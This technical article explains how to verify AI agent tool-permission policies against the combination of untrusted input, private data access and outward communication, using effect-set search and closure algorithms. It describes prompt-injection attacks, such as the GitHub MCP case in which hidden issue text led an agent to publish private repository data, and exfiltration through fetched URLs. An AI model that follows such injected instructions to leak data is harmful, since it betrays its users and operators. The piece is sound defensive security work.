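# Verifying what an AI agent's tool permissions can reach, using sets of accumulated effects

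## AI agents, their tools and the three effects that combine into a leak

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A tool is an ordinary program function, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. On each pass through the loop, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, then either writes a final answer or proposes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads on the next pass. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something in the outside world. It also notes that programmers mostly set a conventional program's steps in advance, while an agent's steps can depend on whatever text its tools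 return.

A permission policy is the set of rules for which tool calls an agent may make. Some rules always apply, such as a ban on deleting files. Others depend on what has already happened in the session, such as a ban on email once the agent has opened the payroll records. Login credentials don't replace these rules. OpenAI warns companies in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining which actions it is authorized to take there.

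The monitor applies the policy. It is a program that receives each proposed call, checks it against the rules, and either passes it to the tool or refuses it. It runs outside the model because the model can fail to follow a rule written into its instructions. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes intercepting every call before it runs, so that the agent cannot get around the rules.

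### Prompt injection

The main reason to distrust an agent's proposals is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads. The attacker puts them in a web page, an email or a comment and waits for an agent to retrieve it. Kim and colleagues call this the indirect form, since the attacker never interacts with the agent. In the direct form, the attacker can write into the agent's input.

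In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) traces the weakness to how models take in text. The operator's instructions, the user's request and the fetched web page are joined into one sequence, and models cannot reliably tell which parts they should obey. Willison had coined the term "prompt injection" some years earlier by analogy with SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user coaxes a model into saying something embarrassing. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem.

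Current models resist prompt injection better than earlier ones did, but the evidence from the summer of 2026 is mixed. Willison (2026) relayed a test that Anthropic had commissioned from a third party, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on the same mode with a claimed success rate of 80% (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*). According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), one version of GPT-5.6 failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, but attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and external content, which is the route that matters for agents. Even a very low failure rate offers limited protection, because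 an attacker can keep trying until something works.

### The three effects

An injected instruction does little harm by itself. It becomes a data leak when the agent can also reach something worth stealing and has a way to send it out. Willison named this combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Each ingredient corresponds to an effect that a tool call can have on a session:

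- U: untrusted input enters.
- S: the agent reads sensitive data.
- X: data leaves, which security engineers call egress.

This attack fails if any one of the three effects is missing. Without U the attacker has no way to instruct the agent, without S there is nothing to steal, and without X the data can't get out. Willison thinks that removing one of the three is the only reliable defence, and that egress is usually the easiest to give up. Egress is also easy to overlook, because a tool that loads an image from a web address can send data out in the address, and so can a link that the agent offers the user to click.

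Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the same observation into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things: [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. [A] and [B] closely match U and S, but [C] is broader than X. Deleting a database changes state without sending anything, so Meta's rule covers it but the trifecta does not.

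Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. The agent may start by browsing the internet with no access to private data, then make a one-way switch to internal systems with outside communication turned off. Such an agent has tools for all three properties, yet no run combines all three. Whether an agent is safe therefore depends on the order in which the policy lets it use its tools, as well as on which tools it has.

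### The GitHub case

In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed in *GitHub MCP Exploited* how the three effects could combine in a widely used product. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories. Its server connects agents to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of attaching tools to models. The researchers posted an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request, on a public repository and hid instructions in it. A user then asked an agent to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the hidden instructions, pulled information from the user's private repositories, and published it in a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leaked details included a salary and a plan to move abroad. The researchers used demonstration repositories, so the case proves that the leak was possible but isn't evidence that anyone suffered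 one.

Reading the issue brought in U, reading the private repositories added S, and publishing the proposed change was X. No tool malfunctioned. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* described everything as "working as designed", and Invariant Labs held that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. That August, GitHub (2025) announced a scanner that looks for credentials in tool calls involving public repositories. The scanner can catch leaked credentials, but not other private data such as salaries.

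By default, the agent program in the demonstration asks its user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls. Users who keep checking may not be much safer. In a study Anthropic published in 2026, 1,053 paid developers were each shown one clearly dangerous command among their usual permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it.

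### Why checking tools one at a time misses the problem

A reviewer who checked the GitHub tools one at a time would have found one that reads issues, one that reads files and one that proposes changes, and would have had no reason to reject any of them. Two studies measure how often this happens with agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. Marketplaces generally vet each skill separately.

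Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, labelled 1,520 skills with the capabilities each appeared to have, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten forbidden combinations of capabilities. Of these skills, 651 contained none of the ten on their own. Those 651 skills form 211,575 possible pairs, and the labels flagged 22.25% of the pairs as containing at least one forbidden combination. The labels came from simple text matching, and human reviewers who audited a sample of the flagged combinations upheld only about 18%. That leaves an estimated 14,000 real combinations in a single marketplace, and a scan of individual skills would find none of them because each skill passes on its own.

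Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, used a stricter test, connecting two skills only if the agent could see the output of the first and pass it to the second. They identified 612 dangerous chains among 13,598 skills that had passed the marketplace's security review. On average, 79.2% of these chains worked when the researchers tried them on nine pairings of agent software and model. They attribute the gap to agents checking permission for each skill they invoke but never for the combination.

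Checking pairs of tools is not enough either. If one tool brings in U, another S and a third X, no two of them complete the trifecta. The check has to cover the whole set of tools, together with the policy that governs them, and determine whether any sequence of allowed calls can combine all three effects.

### Verifying a policy and enforcing it

At run time, the monitor enforces the policy by checking proposed calls one at a time to see whether the policy allows them. Verification happens before deployment and checks the policy itself, by searching every sequence of calls the policy would allow for one that leads to an unsafe outcome.

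Enforcement is only as good as the rules being enforced. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a language model to translate written company policies into rules for a monitor. The model turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Enforcing that rule would have permanently blocked the agent from using any tool. Yu and colleagues' pre-deployment checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline on structural grounds.

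Rules can also be too permissive, which is harder to notice because nothing stops working. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes an agent that may send a report once. Raising its sending quota breaks no legitimate workflow, but it lets the agent send a second report.

A monitor can use the trifecta itself as its rule, remembering U and S and refusing X once both have occurred. Such a policy is almost trivial to verify. But many policies consist of rules about particular tools, such as the limit of one repository per session that Invariant Labs suggested. Reading a dozen such rules doesn't show whether they jointly exclude the trifecta. Doshi and colleagues used Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model exhaustively up to a chosen size, to check a question of this kind. For a calendar agent without a policy, Alloy quickly found sequences in which private data ended up in an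 outside email. With the policy in place, it found none within the bound.

Verification does not replace the monitor, since a verdict about a policy is useless if calls can bypass the policy. Tools also still need vetting, because verification takes the list of each tool's effects as given and misses any effect that is not on the list. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran, 2026) treats vetting as a separate stage before a tool is admitted, because a tool's code may do things that its description leaves out.

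### Leaving the model's behaviour out of the verdict

A check made before deployment cannot predict what the model will do, so the method assumes the model can propose any call at any time. Only the policy limits what happens after a call is proposed.

Other recent work on agent security also avoids relying on the model's restraint. *ToolFence* (2026) assumes a trusted controller between the model and the tools, but does not assume that the model can resist injection. Shivakumar and colleagues aim to stop forbidden calls "even when the agent deliberately proposes them". In practice, a verdict that relied on the model's restraint would lapse whenever someone swapped the model, while a verdict about what is reachable stands until the tools or the policy change. An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how differently models can act when the same actions are reachable. They gave several models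 skills that could together download a program and run it, and asked for exactly that. Claude Haiku 4.5 made at least the download call in all 39 trials and completed the chain in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused.

The method will report sequences that a well-behaved model might never carry out. One could fairly call this pessimistic, given the 720 failed attacks, but I see these reports as identifying where only the model's good behaviour keeps an attacker from the data. The operator can then judge whether that is enough.

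### Five tools for a running example

An office assistant might have five tools. `fetch_page` retrieves a web page and has effect U, since anyone can put text on the web. `read_payroll` opens the company's salary records and has effect S. `send_mail` sends a message to any address and has effect X. `calculator` does arithmetic and has none of the three effects. `read_inbox` has both U and S, because strangers can write to an inbox that also holds private correspondence. The inbox in Meta's own example, an assistant called Email-Bot, also has both effects.

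Giving `fetch_page` only U is a simplification. U is enough for a tool that serves stored copies of pages, but a live request can also send data out in its URL.

A call with effect X is a violation if U and S have both already occurred in the session. Fetching a page, reading the payroll and then sending an email is therefore a violation, regardless of the order of the first two calls. An email sent before those two calls is harmless. Because `read_inbox` has both U and S, reading the inbox and then sending an email is also a violation.

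Reading the payroll and sending an email does not count as a violation if there is no untrusted input, even if the email contains everyone's salary. Leaks like this occur without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that moves a work meeting to make room for a medical appointment and tells a colleague the reason. An operator who wants to rule out such leaks needs a stricter definition, under which any egress after S is a violation.

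## Checking a policy by listing the effect sets an agent can reach

An agent can call its tools in any order and any number of times, so nobody can list every session it might have. Invariant Labs (2025) concluded that a security review has to consider every possible combination of an agent's tools. For 32 tools, that means 2^32 combinations, or about 4.3 billion. But the effects U, S and X form only eight effect sets, however many tools the agent has, so a person can work out by hand which sets a policy lets the agent reach.

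### The model

Let E be the set of effects, here {U, S, X}. A state s ⊆ E is the set of effects that have occurred so far in the session. Every session starts in the empty state ∅. Each tool t has an effect set add(t) and a guard g_t(s), which is true or false in each state. If the guard is true, the monitor allows the call and the session moves from s to s ∪ add(t). If it is false, the monitor refuses the call and the state doesn't change. A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed calls leads to it from ∅.

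In the running example, add(`fetch_page`) = {U}, add(`read_payroll`) = {S}, add(`send_mail`) = {X}, add(`calculator`) = ∅ and add(`read_inbox`) = {U, S}. A violation is an allowed call with effect X from a state that already contains U and S.

A guard can depend only on the effects that have occurred so far. A positive guard requires that some effect has occurred, and a negative guard requires that some effect has not. The policy system *APPA* (2026) has almost the same structure. Each tool declares "effect tokens", and a rule can require a token to be in the session's log already or to be absent from it.

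*APPA* logs a tool's tokens only when the call succeeds. In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, the monitor counts each send against its quota before the tool runs, so failed attempts count too. The search below gives the same answer either way, because a failed call that had no effect leaves the session in a state the search already includes. The choice matters more for a monitor, because an email that timed out may still have arrived. Recording the effects before the call is therefore safer.

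### The search

A breadth-first search lists the reachable states:

1. Put ∅ in a queue and mark it as found.
2. Take the first state s from the queue and go through the tools whose guards are true in s.
3. If calling such a tool from s would be a violation, stop. Follow the stored links from s back to ∅ and return the calls along the way, with the violating call at the end.
4. Otherwise compute s ∪ add(t). If this state is new, mark it as found, store a link to s and t, and put it at the back of the queue.
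5. Repeat from step 2. If the queue runs empty, the policy allows no violation.

No state enters the queue twice, so the search handles at most 2^|E| states and evaluates one guard per tool in each. Five tools and three effects need at most 40 evaluations. (If all the guards are positive, computing a closure is faster still.)

Breadth-first search first reaches each state by a shortest path, so the counterexample it returns is as short as possible. *TLC Model Checker* describes how TLC, the checker for the specification language TLA+, does this search with a queue of unexplored states, a set of explored states and links from which it rebuilds a trace.

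The search needs no limit on session length. Each call on a shortest path adds at least one new effect, so the path to any state has at most |E| calls, and a shortest counterexample has at most |E| + 1. The Alloy check by Doshi and colleagues, described earlier, covered sequences only up to a chosen size. The search by Shivakumar and colleagues is bounded too, but it also tracks arguments, quotas and where each value came from. Effect sets omit these details, which is why so few states are enough.

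### Four policies worked by hand

**(a) Everything allowed.** Suppose the assistant has every tool except `read_inbox`, and every guard is always true. From ∅, the search finds {U}, {S} and {X}, while `calculator` leads back to ∅. From {U} it finds {U,S} and {U,X}. From {S} it finds {S,X}, and {X} leads to nothing new. It then examines {U,S}, where `send_mail` is allowed, and stops. The links give the trace `fetch_page`, `read_payroll`, `send_mail`. If the search continued, it would also find {U,S,X}, so all eight subsets are reachable.

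Some traces that a search returns may not match any realistic attack. In *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, joe-b-security finds these hard to tell from real flaws in practice. A trace of three calls is at least short enough for someone to read and judge.

**(b)** The policy now denies `send_mail` in any state that contains both U and S, and allows everything else. Edison Watch's *OpenEdison*, a proxy between an agent and its MCP tools, handles the trifecta in roughly this way, and also notifies the user when it blocks a call.

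All eight states are still reachable, including {U,S,X}, which the agent can reach by sending an email, then fetching a page, then opening the payroll. That session leaks nothing because the agent sent the email before reading anything. The policy is safe because the guard blocks `send_mail` in {U,S} and {U,S,X}, the only states that contain both U and S.

A checker that tests only whether {U,S,X} is reachable would get this wrong. No other test on the list of reachable states would fix it, because (a) and (b) have the same list. They differ in which calls the agent can make from those states. An X stored in the state records that something left, but not whether it left before or after the agent opened the payroll. The checker should therefore treat egress as an event and test the state just before each outgoing call in the search.

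The state doesn't need to include X here, because no guard in these four policies refers to it and the violation test looks only for U and S in the state. Dropping X leaves four states instead of eight. Storing X is useful when a rule depends on an earlier send, such as a limit of one email per session.

Tools that change the effects of later calls need more care. For example, a call that makes a folder public may send nothing itself, but any file the agent later writes to that folder leaves the company. The model must therefore store "folder is public" as an effect and treat each later write to the folder as egress.

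**(c) Never both U and S.** This policy denies `read_payroll` after U and `fetch_page` after S, and puts no guard on `send_mail`. The search finds six reachable states: ∅, {U}, {S}, {X}, {U,X} and {S,X}. The agent can't reach {U,S} or {U,S,X}, because once it has either U or S, adding the other would need a denied call. None of the six states is a violation, so this policy is safe too.

Policy (b) allows every sequence of calls that (c) allows, and some that (c) blocks. For example, under (b) the agent can compare the payroll with salary figures from the web and show the user the result, as long as it sends no email afterwards. But (b) becomes unsafe if someone installs a second egress tool, such as one that posts comments on a public site, and forgets to guard it. Policy (c) stays safe in that case because the agent still cannot combine U and S.

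**(d) Policy (c) with an unguarded inbox.** Someone adds `read_inbox` to (c) without a guard. One call to it takes the session from ∅ to {U,S}, where `send_mail` is still allowed, so the counterexample is `read_inbox` followed by `send_mail`. This breaks neither of the old rules, because they apply only to the tools that open the payroll and fetch pages, and `read_inbox` adds both effects without using either.

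A single call to `read_inbox` brings in both U and S, so a guard on it that looks at earlier effects doesn't help unless it blocks the inbox entirely. The operator has to remove the inbox or put a guard on `send_mail`. Adding the same inbox to policy (b) would have done no harm, because (b) blocks the email however U and S arrived.

The search also works with other definitions of a violation. Under the stricter one, which counts any egress after S as a violation, both (b) and (c) fail on `read_payroll` followed by `send_mail`.

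### Taking the union of all effects

The simplest check in use takes the union of the effects of all installed tools, ignoring guards and order, and rejects the agent if the union contains U, S and X. Snyk, the security company that owns Invariant Labs, considers any such agent vulnerable.

| Policy | Reachable states | Shortest violation | Union check |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) everything allowed | 8 | `fetch_page`, `read_payroll`, `send_mail` | rejects |
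| (b) no email after U and S | 8 | none | rejects |
| (c) never both U and S | 6 | none | rejects |
| (d) policy (c) plus the inbox | 8 | `read_inbox`, `send_mail` | rejects |

The union check never misses a violation that the search would find. Every reachable state is a subset of the union, so if the union lacks one of the three effects, no session can combine them. For an agent without guards, as in (a), the check is also exact, because the agent can call every tool once and then call an egress tool again. For (b) and (c), it reports a violation even though the guards prevent the leak. An operator who relied on it would have to remove a tool that the assistant could safely keep.

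Alex Chernysh's Bernstein project runs teams of coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, and applies this check before starting each agent. According to Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*, configuration files list which of three capabilities, equivalent to S, U and X, each tool has. If an agent's configured tools together have all three, Bernstein blocks the agent from starting and records this in an audit log. Operators can switch the check to a warning-only mode, which the project recommends when they first try unfamiliar tools.

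Bernstein treats a tool missing from the files as having all three capabilities, so an undeclared `calculator` would be enough to get the assistant refused, even with no other tools installed. The operator can fix this by declaring an empty set for it. This default requires a line of configuration for each harmless tool, but it prevents a dangerous tool from being allowed because someone forgot to declare it.

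Two of the listed tools, `web.fetch` and `fs.read`, are enough to complete the trifecta. Bernstein gives `web.fetch` both untrusted input and external communication, because a request can carry data out in its URL, and `fs.read` adds access to private files. The search finds the same result when neither tool has a guard. The agent fetches a page with hidden instructions, reads a private file, and then fetches an address on the attacker's server with the file's contents in the URL. Of the 19 coding agents in the default table, 16 have all three capabilities on their own, because an agent of this kind can read a repository, open web pages and push code. The project advises operators to narrow what each agent can use.

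The definition of a violation also has a gap for a tool with all three effects. The tool's first call starts from ∅, so testing the earlier state for U and S doesn't catch it, although a single shell command may be able to read a file and upload it. A cautious checker tests s ∪ add(t) instead of s whenever t has effect X. The two tests agree for the five tools of the running example because `send_mail` has only effect X.

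A comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that a check based on coarse tags rejects many harmless combinations. They linked 1,062 popular skills by risk tags alone and got 829,462 candidate combinations. When they tried 500 of these at random on three agent programs, 16.5% of the attacks worked. Their own method links two skills only where the agent can pass data between them. It left 13 chains among the same skills, and all of them worked on at least one program. A failed attack doesn't prove a combination harmless, since they tried each at most twice per program, but the gap between the two methods is large. The effect-set search takes guards into account, which the union check does not, but it would not close this gap because it doesn't check whether data can pass from one tool to the next.

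*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) applies a check similar to the union check to a catalogue of 32 tools, each assigned one of 16 security policies. Before a session starts, the system rejects any set of tools that combines confidential data with an outward-facing tool, whatever the order of use and whether or not untrusted input is involved. In the more lenient of its two modes, it blocks 42.5% of all pairs of policies and 60.5% of triples. These rates depend on the catalogue, in which the policy for sending email cannot be combined with any of the other 15.

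Their system also has a runtime check, which tracks the most sensitive data the session has touched and blocks outgoing calls based on it, much as (b) does. In one demonstration, an agent queries salary data and then tries to upload a file to the cloud, and the runtime check stops the upload. But the first check's rule should have prevented a session with both tools from starting. If a union-style check runs first, a check that respects order has little left to block, except when a tool opens something more sensitive than its declared level.

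Some analysers do read the guards. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) gives an agent short-lived permissions, each of which can require or exclude other permissions. Before deployment, its analyser works out which permissions an agent can hold together. On a customer-service policy with eight permissions, it classified all 28 pairs and found no way for the agent to hold access to sensitive data together with external communication. It also found that the agent could never obtain the permission to delete a customer, because one rule required what another excluded. The effect-set search can detect the same kind of mistake without extra computation, by finding tools whose guards are false in every reachable state and which the agent can therefore never use.

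AgentCap turns any ban on three groups of permissions into bans on each pair. If an operator wrote the trifecta as a ban on three groups, one per effect, the agent could hold only one of the three at a time. The reachable states would be ∅, {U}, {S} and {X}, and an agent that had fetched a web page could not send any email while its permission to fetch was still valid. Policy (b) prevents the same leak and leaves all eight states reachable.

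### Adding more effects

The trifecta leaves out deletion. A policy can cover it by adding an effect D for destructive writes and treating a call with effect D as a violation if U is already in the state. This requires no new states, because D is checked as an event, as X was, and the state already tracks U. An effect needs to be stored in the state only when a guard or violation test depends on whether it happened earlier. Forbidding email after a deletion, for example, would require storing D, which raises the bound from 8 states to 16.

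Each additional stored effect doubles the maximum number of states. That maximum is 1,024 for ten effects, about a million for twenty, and more than a billion for thirty. An ordinary computer can still handle twenty effects easily. The number of tools matters much less, because each new tool adds only one guard evaluation per state.

MCP servers can already describe some of these effects. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on tool annotations describes four hints that a server can attach to a tool: whether it is read-only, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with the outside world. By default, a tool without hints counts as destructive and open to the outside. The hints can help with D, but they are less useful for the trifecta because none of them marks private data, and contact with the outside world could mean U,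 X or both. The project also warns that clients must not trust hints from a server they don't trust.

Code execution is harder to label with a single letter because a tool that runs arbitrary code can do whatever its environment permits. Its effect set should include S if it can read private files, and both U and X if it has network access. Bernstein's default for `shell.exec` includes private data and external communication but not untrusted input, even though a shell with network access can download a web page.

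Li and colleagues also search for untrusted text that ends up in an agent's memory or configuration. Such text outlives the session, so a later session that loads the memory should start from {U} instead of ∅. The rest of the search is unchanged. Under policy (c), the agent could then never open the payroll.

Sensitivity often comes in levels instead of a single yes or no. Schneider and colleagues use four: public, internal, confidential and restricted. The state then records the highest level the session has read so far, and a call to an egress tool is a violation if that level is above the highest level the tool may send. The recorded level has four possible values, so it multiplies the number of states by four, whereas three separate yes-or-no effects for the levels above public would multiply it by eight. With U and X stored as before, that makes 16 states, twice as many as with a yes-or-no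 S. The five levels that Shivakumar and colleagues use would make 20.

Counting works in a similar way. To allow up to two emails per session, the model needs two stored effects, "one email sent" and "two emails sent", and two copies of `send_mail`. The first copy is available only before any email is sent, and the second only after exactly one. Only three of the four subsets of these effects can occur, because the second email cannot come before the first. A quota of n emails multiplies the number of states by n + 1, so small quotas are practical to check. A limit of a thousand calls would make the search about a thousand times longer, so the operator might do better to leave that counting to the monitor.

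## Three meanings of "monotone" and what each makes possible

Research on access control and agent security uses "monotone" for three different properties. One concerns what a session does to the state, another how the state affects which calls the policy allows, and the third what happens when someone edits the policy. A checker that assumes one property when only another holds can pass an unsafe policy, so each needs its own name.

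| Property | Definition | Typical exception |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating | Every call leads from s to a state s′ with s ⊆ s′ | A permission expires |
| Order-preserving | If s ⊆ s′, the policy allows in s′ every call that it allows in s | "No email after U and S" |
| Policy monotonicity | Adding a rule never takes away anything that the policy allowed | A deny rule |

All four example policies are accumulating, because a call can only add effects to the state. Policy (b) blocks email once U and S have both occurred. It is not order-preserving, because the agent can send an email in state ∅ but not in the larger state {U,S}.

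Whether (b) has policy monotonicity depends on how the operator writes it. If one rule allows every tool and another denies the email, adding the deny rule removes a permission. If the operator instead uses a language that has only allow rules, and writes one that allows email "unless U and S have both occurred", any further rule can only allow more. A flat ban on `calculator`, by contrast, keeps the model order-preserving, because the tool's guard is false in every state, but violates policy monotonicity, because adding the ban takes a tool away.

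### Accumulating effects keep counterexamples short

In every accumulating model with a finite E, any reachable state can be reached in at most |E| calls, a limit that breadth-first search relies on. To prove this, we can take any sequence of allowed calls from ∅ to a state s and delete the calls that left the state unchanged. Each remaining call still starts from the same state as before, and guards depend only on the state, so the policy still allows it. Each remaining call also adds at least one new effect, and effects never disappear, so at most |s| calls remain, and |s| ≤ |E|.

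A violation takes one more call, so a search of all sequences of up to |E| + 1 calls is complete. If it finds no violation, longer sessions contain none. The proof holds whether the guards are positive or negative, so it covers policies (b) and (c) as well as (a).

In the running example, only U and S need storing, so the limit is three calls. With five tools there are 155 sequences of one to three calls, and trying them all would settle the question for sessions of any length. The limit can't be lowered in general, because policy (a) without the inbox needs all three calls. Users of a bounded checker such as Alloy can also use the limit to decide how large a bound to set.

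If calls can remove effects, this argument fails. Effects can then behave like the digits of a binary counter, and the shortest route to a state may pass through every other state. With ten effects, that route can take up to 1,023 calls instead of ten.

The bound limits how long a counterexample can be, but not how many states the search has to visit. Avoiding that search requires the model to be order-preserving too.

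### Order-preserving steps lead to one largest state

A positive guard only requires effects to be present, so once it is true, it stays true as the state grows. If every guard is positive, the model is order-preserving. The usual remedy for the trifecta is a negative guard called "deny after taint", which blocks egress once the session has touched untrusted or sensitive data.

With positive guards, making a call never rules out another call later. If an attacker can reach two states by different sequences of calls, they can run one sequence after the other. The policy still allows each call in the second sequence because the call now starts from a larger state. The resulting state contains both of the original states. Applying this to all the reachable states shows that one of them contains all the others.

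That largest state is the closure, and a short derivation shows how to find it. For any state s, let

F(s) = s ∪ ⋃ {add(t) : g_t(s) is true}.

F adds the effects of every tool the agent can call in s. Applying it repeatedly from ∅ gives a chain, ∅ ⊆ F(∅) ⊆ F(F(∅)) ⊆ …, which stops growing after at most |E| rounds. The final set C satisfies F(C) = C and is called a fixed point.

C is the smallest fixed point. Suppose D is another fixed point. Then ∅ ⊆ D, and because the guards are positive, F preserves inclusion, so F(∅) ⊆ F(D) = D. Repeating this step shows that D contains every later set in the chain, so C ⊆ D.

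The agent can reach C, because tools available at the start of a round stay available while the agent calls the others. It can't get outside C, because any call the policy allows in a smaller state is also allowed in C, where the call's effects are already present.

Checking the policy now requires examining only one state, C. A violation is possible exactly when C contains U and S and the policy allows some egress tool in C. The naive test of whether the agent can reach {U,S,X} gave the wrong answer for policy (b), but it is correct here. If X is in C, the agent was able to call an egress tool at some point, and because the guards are positive, it can call that tool again after U and S.

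The definition of a violation has to be order-preserving too. The trifecta meets this requirement, because adding effects to a state that contains U and S doesn't make an email from it harmless. A rule that forbids payments without prior approval fails it, because adding the approval makes a payment acceptable. If the agent can request approval but can also pay at any time, paying immediately is a violation. A test of C alone misses it because the closure contains the approval. Rules of the form "never X before Y" therefore need the full search even when every guard is positive.

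### Computing the closure in linear time

The chain of sets is easy to compute directly, but it examines every tool again in each round. A faster method keeps a counter for each tool:

1. Set each tool's counter to the number of effects that its guard requires. For each effect, list the tools that require it.
2. Mark any starting effects as reached and put them on a to-do list. Do the same with the effects of every tool whose counter is zero.
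3. Take an effect off the to-do list and subtract one from the counter of each tool that requires it.
4. When a tool's counter reaches zero, mark its new effects as reached and put them on the to-do list.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the list is empty. The reached effects are the closure.

If a guard offers alternatives, such as "after U or after S", the model needs one copy of the tool for each alternative.

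Suppose the office assistant also has a tool `sign_in` with effect L, for "logged in". The policy allows `read_payroll` only after L, and `send_mail` only after both L and S. The counters start at 0 for `fetch_page` and `sign_in`, 1 for `read_payroll` and 2 for `send_mail`. The algorithm first adds U and L to the list. Processing L reduces the counter for `read_payroll` to 0, which adds S. Processing S then reduces the counter for `send_mail` to 0, which adds X. The closure is {U,L,S,X}, so the policy is unsafe. If the algorithm also records which tool added each effect, it can return the trace `fetch_page`, `sign_in`, `read_payroll`, `send_mail`. Traces found this way aren't always the shortest, whereas breadth-first search would find a shortest one.

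The same counters also show when a rule blocks too much. Yu and colleagues' faulty rule required authentication before any tool could be used, including the tools that authenticate. Under that rule, every counter would stay above zero and the closure would be empty.

In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) gives a version of this algorithm for AI systems. With n effects and m tools that have at most k prerequisites each, it runs in O(n + mk) time, because each effect enters the list at most once and each prerequisite lowers a counter at most once. With thirty effects, the full search might visit a billion states, while computing the closure takes at most thirty additions to the list.

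The algorithm printed in the paper lacks the second half of step 2, which anyone who copies it should add. The printed version updates a counter only when a prerequisite arrives, so a tool with no prerequisites never runs. None of the five tools in the running example has prerequisites, so the printed algorithm, started from ∅, would return ∅ and approve policy (a), even though three calls under that policy can leak the payroll.

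### Two safe agents can be unsafe together

Spera's framework describes what an AI system can do as a set of capabilities, with rules for how some capabilities lead to others. The rules form a hypergraph, in which an arrow can start from several capabilities instead of just one, as in an ordinary graph. The arrow applies only when the system has all of them. A tool that requires two effects is a rule of this kind.

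Because of these joint prerequisites, checking that each agent is safe on its own doesn't show that they are safe together. Spera's proof uses only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ can't reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can.

In the running example, one agent might have `fetch_page` and another might have `read_payroll` and `send_mail`. Each is safe alone under the trifecta definition, because the first never adds S and the second never adds U. If the two agents share a session or pass text to each other, an instruction on a web page can reach the agent that can read the payroll.

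A graph with only one-to-one arrows could not represent this failure. Every chain of arrows in such a graph starts from a single capability, which at least one of the two agents already had. Combining the agents therefore lets them reach only what one of them could already reach alone.

Spera acknowledges that it is "not a new mathematical observation" that safe sets can combine into unsafe ones. Maarten van Emden and Robert Kowalski's 1976 work on logic programs already contained the underlying mathematics, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine privileges. Spera presents the application to AI agents as his contribution. The practical remedy is simply to pool the agents' tools and recompute the closure.

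Spera examined 900 tool-use trajectories from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint prerequisite in 42.6% of them (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench). These prerequisites are ordinary dependencies, such as a step that needs the results of two earlier searches, so the figure measures how often a one-to-one graph would misdescribe a task, not how often agents leak data. A program inferred the ToolBench dependencies, and two annotators checked a tenth of the trajectories. Replication on two further benchmarks was still pending.

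Some of the paper's other theorems should be read with caution. According to one, capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that adding a capability to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller one. The three-capability example contradicts this, because adding u₂ to the empty set gains only u₂, while adding it to {u₁} gains both u₂ and f.

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. It can be recognised quickly by computing the closure of the set, then the closure with each member left out in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes eleven runs of a linear-time algorithm. Yet another theorem classifies this recognition problem as coNP-complete, which would make a fast method very unlikely. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take exponential time, since there can be exponentially many.

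A companion paper, Spera (2026), in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, shows that the framework is equivalent to a small part of Datalog, a database language made of if-then rules. "If the agent has u₁ and u₂, it has f" is a Datalog rule in which every fact is a plain yes or no. Spera gives translations in both directions that preserve the closure. (This paper attributes the 42.6% to a telecoms deployment with 12 capabilities, which conflicts with the account in the first.)

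The translation lets a policy checker use established database methods. When an operator installs a tool, the checker can extend the old closure instead of starting again. Removing a tool is harder, because some of the effects it provided may still be reachable without it. Database systems handle this by deleting everything that depended on the removed rule, then restoring whatever the remaining rules can still derive.

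The equivalence also makes the limits of closure precise. In this part of Datalog, adding a fact never undoes a conclusion, so if a set of capabilities is unsafe, every set that contains it is also unsafe. The language therefore can't express a policy in which gaining S removes the agent's access to email.

### Closure rejects policies (b) and (c)

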